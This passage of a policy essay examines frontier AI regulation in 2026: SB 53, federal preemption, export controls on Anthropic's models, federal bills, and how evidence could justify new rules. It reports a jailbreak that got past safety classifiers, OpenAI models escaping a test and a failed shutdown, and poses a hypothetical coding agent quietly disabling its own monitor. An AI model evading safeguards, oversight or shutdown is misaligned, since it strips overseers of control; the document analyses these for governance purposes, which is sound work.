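The EU requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to reduce that risk, whereas SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own plan. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code that OpenAI and other developers have signed also sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The July attack may therefore have been reportable in the EU though not in California, since one of the models involved was not a pre-release model.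 The Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026, after the July attack and before the September one.

### Uses, models or companies

Rules on uses apply to what someone does with AI, such as screening job applicants or setting insurance prices. Most existing law works this way, and so do the parts of the EU AI Act on high-risk systems. This makes sense when the danger depends on the setting, since the same model can write birthday cards and advise on cancer treatment. But a hospital that buys a model cannot repair a fault in its training. And on 20 September, there was no user to whom such a rule could apply.

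A rule on models can bind the developer earlier. Computing power is a convenient trigger for such a rule because a company can estimate it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, and becomes a worse one as engineers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027.

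Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argued for regulating companies instead. Their rules would apply to companies that meet a trigger such as a very large research budget, and would cover how the whole company develops AI, including its security and internal experiments. This approach best suits the September episode, because the company's filters and shutdown system failed, which would have mattered whichever model was running. However, a small company with a dangerous model would escape the rules. SB 53 combines the two approaches by using a computing threshold for models and a revenue threshold for its heavier duties, and the legislature acknowledges in its findings that further legislation may one day be needed for smaller companies.

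How much existing law can do about frontier AI depends on where one thinks the main dangers lie. Someone who thinks they come from uses will find fairly few gaps, since hospitals, employers and banks already answer to regulators. But most of those regulators have no authority over what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic, which worries other people more.

### The dispute over federal override

Many companies that accept regulation want it to come from the federal government. OpenAI supported California's two audit laws while urging Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because they would give the state its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Congressman Ro Khanna does not regret opposing SB 1047 and still thinks the federal government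 is the better regulator.

There is a good practical argument for a single federal standard. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and filing separate reports with fifty states would not make it proportionately safer. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that California lacks. But Congress has so far come closer to stopping state laws than to replacing them. In 2025, Government Technology reported that Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and bills to settle the matter are still before Congress.

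SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a developer can meet the act's duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that California has accepted as at least equally strict. But the act bars local governments from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The effect of a federal override would depend on its wording. If Congress set strong national duties and displaced only the state frontier laws, companies would have one regulator and injured people could still sue under state law. If it displaced the frontier laws without replacing them, a developer whose model escaped during training would face only negligence and computer-crime law. A broad ban on state "regulation" of AI could weaken even those, because a company might argue that a jury verdict over its chatbot counts as regulation. SB 53 avoids a similar problem with a savings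 clause.

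## Using export-control law to restrict AI models

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful AI models, although Congress has never given any agency the job of approving AI models. The department relied on export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. Many lawyers and lawmakers concluded that the law had a gap and that officials had stretched an old power to fill it.

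Using export-control law to restrict AI models shows a need for new rules only if the officials had a proper aim, no other existing power suited it better, and export-control law served it badly. Officials may also choose an old power because it is quick and secret. When British prosecutors stretched forgery law to cover hacking, the courts eventually ruled that it did not fit. But Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, and the government withdrew it 18 days later, so the public has had to rely mostly on lawyers' opinions to judge whether export-control law fit.

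### What Mythos showed

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A list of flaws that helps a bank repair its software can also help a thief break in. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work.

According to The Week's *AI*, the first Mythos model had already "spooked the national security apparatus" that spring and helped turn the White House away from its hands-off policy. The article also attributes the change to other countries drafting AI rules and to David Sacks, an industry ally, losing his post as White House AI adviser in March.

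Mythos was good evidence of a danger but weaker evidence of a gap in the law, because computer-crime law already covered anyone who used it to hack. The gap was that nobody had to show such a model to the government before releasing it. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) points out that President Trump scrapped President Biden's requirement that companies share safety-test results.

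### Executive Order 14409

Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. Others in Trump's circle resisted even voluntary vetting. In May, Trump put off signing an order after Sacks reportedly warned him that voluntary vetting would amount to licensing and that a later president could make it compulsory (Fortune, 2026, citing Politico).

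Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to set a threshold of hacking ability above which a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other partners, and can choose to work with officials to select those partners. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme.

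Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limits only what officials can do under that section. A later savings clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences. The department used that power to impose a licence requirement ten days after Trump signed the order.

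### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards because it is for the general public. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around such safeguards. Amazon reported it to the administration on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

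Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately impose an immediate licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain why officials saw that risk.

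The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

The government and Anthropic disagree about why the export controls were imposed. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

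Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws. People close to Anthropic said that officials had given it 90 minutes to withdraw the models and had provided no details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same.

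The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, but Anthropic had shown her the report. The government has not published its evaluation, and outsiders have no good way to tell who refused what on the phone.

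### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained under export control. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

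Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

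### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a Commerce Department regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent "is informed" letters, usually to stop American companies from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to stop people from using an AI model.

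To defend the order in court, the department would have had to establish three things.

| What the department had to show | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| The model is controlled technology | A model's weights, the numbers it runs on, fit the definition fairly well | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Using the model remotely counts as exporting it | Rivals can train a copy on its answers, and some answers may themselves be controlled information | The department has said since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export |
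| The risk justified a worldwide restriction | Foreign intelligence services would want these hacking abilities | The regulation concerns particular countries, and the order also covered allies |

The second step, treating access to a model as an export, is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model to a finished computer program. Giving a foreigner in the United States the human-readable source code of a controlled program counts as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the program an export, the possibility of copying a model from its answers probably doesn't make access to the model an export either. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more sympathetic to the government's position.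 He thought the legal framework was plausible on its face and noted that instructions for a cyber attack might count as controlled information. But he thought a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

Lawyers also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 to let the department control remote access. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked this power. This reverse implication is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt and only one chamber had passed this one. The department's own published opinions are better evidence.

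An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for the suit.

The legal objections alone do not prove that Congress needs to act, because the department might have had a better power and failed to use it. The Harvard essay considers two alternatives and finds both weaker. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and an emergency order on communications technology was aimed at imports. This supports the view that there was an institutional gap, with no agency having clear authority to stop the release of a dangerous model.

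The order's effects are further evidence that export law was a poor fit. Export law restricts access by nationality, but the danger depended on what a user intended to do. Read literally, the order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who might have been repairing the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein had warned that controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

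### Did existing powers work?

A supporter of the government can point out that within 18 days Anthropic had strengthened a safeguard and promised closer cooperation, far sooner than any bill could have passed. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. When OpenAI released its next model widely in July after talks with the government, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive". If officials had needed to write detailed rules first, they might have written them for the wrong danger.

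But the 18 days are weak evidence that the power worked well. Anthropic says it was willing to fix the problem from the start, and if so, a phone call with the technical details might have achieved as much. Anthropic was also unusually cooperative. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler what would compel the next company to come forward. If a company had stayed online and gone to court, the government would have had to defend the most doubtful part of its case.

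Critics objected most to the lack of any standard. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, and whether he had skipped the consultation with other agencies and the public that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that the kind of letter used to impose the controls needed no review by other agencies. An administration official had told Axios that other models did not reach the level of danger set by Mythos, but nobody has published that level, so developers can't test their models against it.

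In late June the administration also persuaded OpenAI, without sending a letter, to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to about twenty government-approved partners. After Sol's wider release, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the result as a policy that shaped the industry "without ever spelling out the rules".

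Some of the problems would have remained under a better statute. Nobody in industry or government had an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was, and a source told Axios that such a scale might have made the controls unnecessary. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The federal centre that tests models was also short of funds, which Congress could fix with money alone; its budget was $15 million, and one think tank estimated that it needed $84 million.

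The power also covers only part of the danger that worried officials. It applies when foreigners get access to a model, so it would have been little use against the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of the company's own test. The June episode is fair evidence that officials with a determined minister and a willing company can get one safeguard changed quickly, but it offers little evidence that they can do so lawfully, consistently or against resistance.

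### Why companies asked for rules

Technology investors had donated heavily to Trump's campaign, hoping for less regulation. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by late June, executives at frontier AI companies were telling Politico that his improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Paul Lekas, of a trade association that represents leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process". Others were afraid that the White House would retaliate if they pressed it.

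The timing suggests that Mythos's abilities did not change these executives' minds. Those abilities had alarmed officials by spring, yet opponents of the executive order were still fighting voluntary tests in late May. The executives complained after the government had shut off one company's models and restricted another's launch. They also asked mainly for a predictable procedure, which someone could want even if they thought the danger was exaggerated. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who was about to join OpenAI, thought the government was probably overreacting, though he called its concerns "100 percent legitimate."

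It is hard to tell whether a company objects to official discretion on principle or out of self-interest, because unpredictable delays cost it money. Self-interest can also lead large companies to support regulation. Reason, a libertarian magazine, recalled that Mark Zuckerberg accepted the case for regulating Facebook in 2018 while admitting that large companies could comply more easily than small ones. But in 2026, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, according to Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026). Their worry suggests that tighter rules would not simply have favoured big companies.

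Anthropic's position did not change in June. The day before the letter arrived, The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the company wanted the government to have authority to block dangerous deployments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for this in an essay that month, on condition that outside experts assessed the risk and the law guarded against political favouritism. Anthropic was preparing to go public and may have expected to cope well with such a law. Still, it asked for a power that the government could use against it, and it repeated the request the night it lost access to its own models. This is better evidence of conviction than a complaint about delays.

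Many had wanted clear public rules, but the administration produced a voluntary testing framework instead. Gioino (2026) reported that the administration had finished the framework by 4 August and was meeting companies to discuss it. Two days later, Techdirt complained that the White House was keeping the text secret.

### The federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed several laws on frontier AI, and the proposals rest on different ideas about what existing law lacks.

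| Proposal | What it would do | Gap it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted technology | Export law does not cover access over the internet |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; block state laws on AI development for three years | The public lacks information, and state rules may conflict |
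| Hawley and Blumenthal | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Testing depends on informal arrangements |
| Lieu and Moran, AI Kill Switch Act | Require a means of shutting down powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use | No agency can clearly order a shutdown |

The June controls did not prompt all of these bills. The House had passed the first in January, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed theirs by 4 June, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act in July after the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu and Obernolte had both signed the June letter demanding reasons from Lutnick. Lieu's objection to an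 unexplained shutdown is consistent with his later proposal for a shutdown power, provided that the statute sets out when officials can use it.

The first proposal would settle whether the Commerce Department can repeat its June action, but it would not supply a standard for doing so and would leave nationality as the test. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) also warns that export controls have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

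People who want stronger regulation have criticized the Obernolte–Trahan bill because it would displace state laws such as California's. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding the states if the federal standard is too weak, and wants independent testing. Trahan calls her bill a start, and says it would put AI safety in the open, under the Commerce Department, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". That would address the complaint about secrecy in June better than the complaint that nobody had clear authority, since publishing a framework does not give officials the power to stop a release.

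Josh Hawley described his bill as putting "a little more process" around tests the administration was already doing. An opponent can fairly ask why a working informal arrangement needs a statute, and the best answer is that the next administration could drop the arrangement. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that the kill-switch bill makes a hard problem look simple. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September supports this argument, since ordering the use of a kill switch doesn't help if the switch doesn't work.

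Opponents of all such bills argue that companies can police themselves and that restrictions would help China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that House Speaker Mike Johnson took this view, and that Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The June controls are his best example of that power, but they also best show the defects his critics see in it. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, was working on another bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released it and he was unsure that it would advance.

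The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of the next Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 17 November, counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the next House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the next Senate, with a few seats undecided. The firm expects AI to be near the top of the agenda in January and predicts hearings on export controls, which may bring out the evidence behind the June letter. None of the four proposals had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

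Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if Democrats won every undecided seat, they would need at least 24 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in the Cato Institute article *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. If that forecast is right, a law that requires companies to publish safety plans is more likely to be enacted than one that lets officials block a release, the power the Commerce Department tried to find in export law.

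## Evidence that could settle the question for frontier AI

An unnecessary law that lets officials block the release of an AI model does far more damage than an unnecessary law that makes companies publish their safety plans. Lawmakers therefore need better evidence before they give officials the power to block a release. Since 2024, much of the argument over frontier AI has been about how much evidence is enough and who has to produce it.

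### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but with AI some of the evidence is also becoming less reliable. Models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

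Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) in response to the fight over California's SB 1047. They argued that "highly committal policy" needs strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because a major law passed without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Marginal risk matters a great deal in judging whether existing rules suffice. For example, if a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information that is already in a library, the law on poisons probably works as well as it did before.

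Bommasani and colleagues also recommended more transparency, early-warning tests and reports of incidents such as model theft. Others used the demand for evidence mainly as a reason to wait. The investor Martin Casado, for example, wanted to keep existing regulations until people understood AI's marginal risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding proof can stop anyone from finding it. Companies hold much of the evidence and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for years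 by calling for more research. They also complain, fairly, that the 2024 proposal did not disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen signatories, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

In their best argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which would produce the missing information. They list fifteen such measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

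Unnecessary paperwork is a greater risk for small developers than Casper and colleagues suggest when they call it "practically negligible". A reporting rule also collects only what its wording covers, as California learned after the attack on Hugging Face. But the two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest, because both want more disclosure and monitoring. They differ mostly over what lawmakers should do before the evidence is available. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* offers a partial solution by counting simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm.

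### A worked example of the threshold

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a frontier AI accident would cause $100 billion in damage that existing rules would not prevent, and a licensing rule would cost $200 million a year and prevent a fifth of such accidents. The rule's expected yearly benefit is a fifth of the damage, or $20 billion, multiplied by the yearly probability of an accident. That benefit exceeds the rule's cost if the probability is above 1 percent a year ($200 million divided by $20 billion).

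| Rule | Yearly cost | Damage from one accident | Share of accidents prevented | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | $200 million | $100 billion | 20% | 1% |
| Licensing, smaller accident | $200 million | $10 billion | 20% | 10% |
| Incident reporting | $10 million | $100 billion | 5% | 0.2% |

A lawmaker who puts the probability of the larger accident at 0.5 percent a year should reject licensing and accept incident reporting.

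The chance to learn more by waiting can change how likely a danger must be to justify licensing. Suppose it is uncertain whether the danger is real. If it is, the larger accident has a 4 percent chance of happening each year, so licensing prevents an expected $800 million of damage a year. Licensing costs $200 million a year, which is wasted if the danger isn't real. With no prospect of learning more, licensing is worthwhile if the danger is at least 25 percent likely to be real.

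Now suppose that a year of research would settle the matter, but that a licensing law passed today would stay in force for ten years whatever the research found. If *q* is the probability that the danger is real, acting now is worth 8,000*q* − 2,000 over the ten years, in millions of dollars. Waiting is worth 5,400*q*, because lawmakers would then pay for nine years of licensing only if the danger was real. Acting now is better only if *q* is above about 77 percent. If lawmakers could repeal the law after a year, the threshold would fall back to 25 percent. Much of the value of waiting therefore comes from the difficulty of undoing a rule, so an expiry date makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

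The argument for process rules also works in this example. Suppose lawmakers think there is only a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and they will learn the truth only if companies have to report incidents for a year. The reports cost $10 million and don't prevent any harm themselves. But there is a 10 percent chance that they reveal a real danger, and nine years of licensing would then be worth $5.4 billion after costs, so the expected value of the reports is $540 million. Real reports would be far less conclusive, but even if they were ten times less likely to reveal the danger, they would still be worth more than they cost.

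This calculation requires someone to estimate the probabilities first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, think it is meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), because there are no past data to check the estimates against. If they are right, nobody can finish the calculation for the largest harms. But lawmakers who keep the existing rules for that reason are still assuming that the risk is tolerable.

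### If-then commitments

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises that take effect when a model reaches a stated capability. The developer must then have agreed safeguards ready, delaying release if necessary. Someone who expects a capability to be decades away can easily accept such a promise, because it will require little of them until then. In a later paper, Karnofsky (2024) considered which capabilities could serve as triggers.

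Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to draw up a similar blueprint, matching conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted its "striking resemblance" to if-then commitments. A legislature could go further and pass a law that takes effect only if a government laboratory finds that a model can, for example, guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Casper and colleagues found the blueprint too vague to be useful, and it does leave the hardest part, choosing the triggers, for later.

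Companies have already acted on triggers of this kind. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the companies chose the triggers and judged the results themselves, and most such commitments remain voluntary.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done so, and the post concludes that companies should pause now. That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because nobody made the commitment and "what looks like" deception could cover many behaviours. But people do get used to new capabilities, and may then decide that these were never the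 real danger. A useful trigger therefore needs an exact test, a tester independent of the developer, and a consequence agreed in advance.

### Incident reports, exercises and audits

Incident reports could show how existing rules work in practice, but few countries collect them systematically. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

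Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded which rule applied, when the authorities found out and what they could have ordered. The number of incidents alone would not settle much, because a rise could mean that AI had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest. A few serious events in which no official could act would be much better evidence of a gap in the rules than a hundred clear violations of existing rules.

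In the United States, no federal body is well placed to collect such reports. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor the federal centre that tests AI models can require companies to report incidents. He proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass reports to specialist teams, each with a response plan ready. It would start as a voluntary pilot, which is realistic but would let a company with something to hide stay out.

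Mehta would test his system with exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. Lawyers could test existing law in a similar way. Suppose a company's coding agent quietly switches off part of the system that monitors it. An engineer notices two days later, but managers keep the agent running because a product launch depends on it. Nobody has been hurt. The organisers would give officials and company lawyers only the information each would actually have, then ask them who must report what, whether anyone can demand the activity logs, and whether anyone can order the company to stop running the agent.

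An exercise in which officials respond to a hypothetical AI incident could test whether existing rules suffice. Finding a clear legal power that they could use in time would support the claim that the rules do. Otherwise, the exercise would reveal a gap without anyone having to be harmed first. Because the organisers can choose an incident that favours their own view, supporters and opponents of new rules should each supply some of the scenarios and agree beforehand on what would count as an adequate response.

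An audit can check whether regulators get the information that an exercise assumes they have. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used companies' published safety frameworks and current law to work out who controls what when a typical developer uses an AI coding agent internally. It found about fifty points that were incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents were fairly detailed on access controls and monitoring, and they named someone who could expand the agent's use, but they did not name who could pause or restrict it or who was responsible for reporting incidents.

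Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such people without saying so. Their findings are about what an outsider can verify, so they are better evidence of missing information than of bad management. A regulator could ask for each missing item, time the answer and check it against the company's records. Complete answers within days would be good evidence that the regulator can enforce the law. If the company refused and the regulator could not compel it to answer, or if the regulator's staff could not interpret the logs, there would be an institutional gap.

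### What court rulings could add

The states' lawsuits against OpenAI concern a released chatbot. A ruling on harm from an internal test would do more to clarify the disputed part of the law, especially if a judge had to decide whether a developer is liable for a break-in that nobody intended. A settlement would leave that question unresolved.

Liability can also discourage companies from producing evidence. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may show the documents to a jury. A company that faces only the threat of lawsuits may therefore have a reason not to investigate its own models too closely. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document their risks and let courts compare those documents with other developers' records. That requirement would be a new rule that strengthens liability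 law, so even if injured people won many lawsuits after that, their victories would not prove that the old rules were enough alone.

### What would change forecasters' minds

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what evidence would bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together. For the study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events a few years ahead. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well.

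For eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and met in pairs by video. They and the organisers proposed about 250 questions that events might answer by 2030. For the most promising ones, each person estimated how likely the event was and, if it happened, how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity did not recover.

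The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited governments' new interest in AI rather than anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

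A question was informative if the event it asked about was reasonably likely and would change someone's estimate a lot. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and a 35 percent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent. If it doesn't, she would lower it to about 16 percent. For Alice, that question would be about as useful as the best ones the study found for the concerned group.

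| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing group METR, or a similar one, finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
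| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

These are group medians, so they do not combine as neatly as one person's estimates would. The METR question was among the best for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The expected narrowing is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1 percent, since a higher chance would imply a current risk above 0.1 percent.

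Each group would also respond most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The sceptics and the concerned disagreed sharply about whether the United States would require testing, but learning the answer would not change either group's median estimate of the danger from AI.

The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because of their strong disagreement. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, also recommended many of the concerned participants. More importantly, participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and someone who thinks that chance is tiny can still want incidents reported.

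The gap between the groups may therefore matter less for the law than it seems. Even the sceptics' 0.12 percent, if it meant the deaths of eight billion people, would amount to nearly ten million expected deaths. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. But this reasoning could justify a rule against almost any imaginable catastrophe, so a proposed rule also needs separate evidence that it would reduce the risk.

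The sceptics have so far underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while AI experts said 2030. Bengio and colleagues record that leading systems reached that standard in 2025. A secondary account, You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

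These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities, but a weaker reason to accept the concerned group's view of catastrophe, since the study found that progress in many capabilities would change few minds about that risk. The METR question can stay open until the end of 2030. OpenAI's models escaped containment twice in 2026, but the accounts of those events do not describe a model that did all three things in the question.

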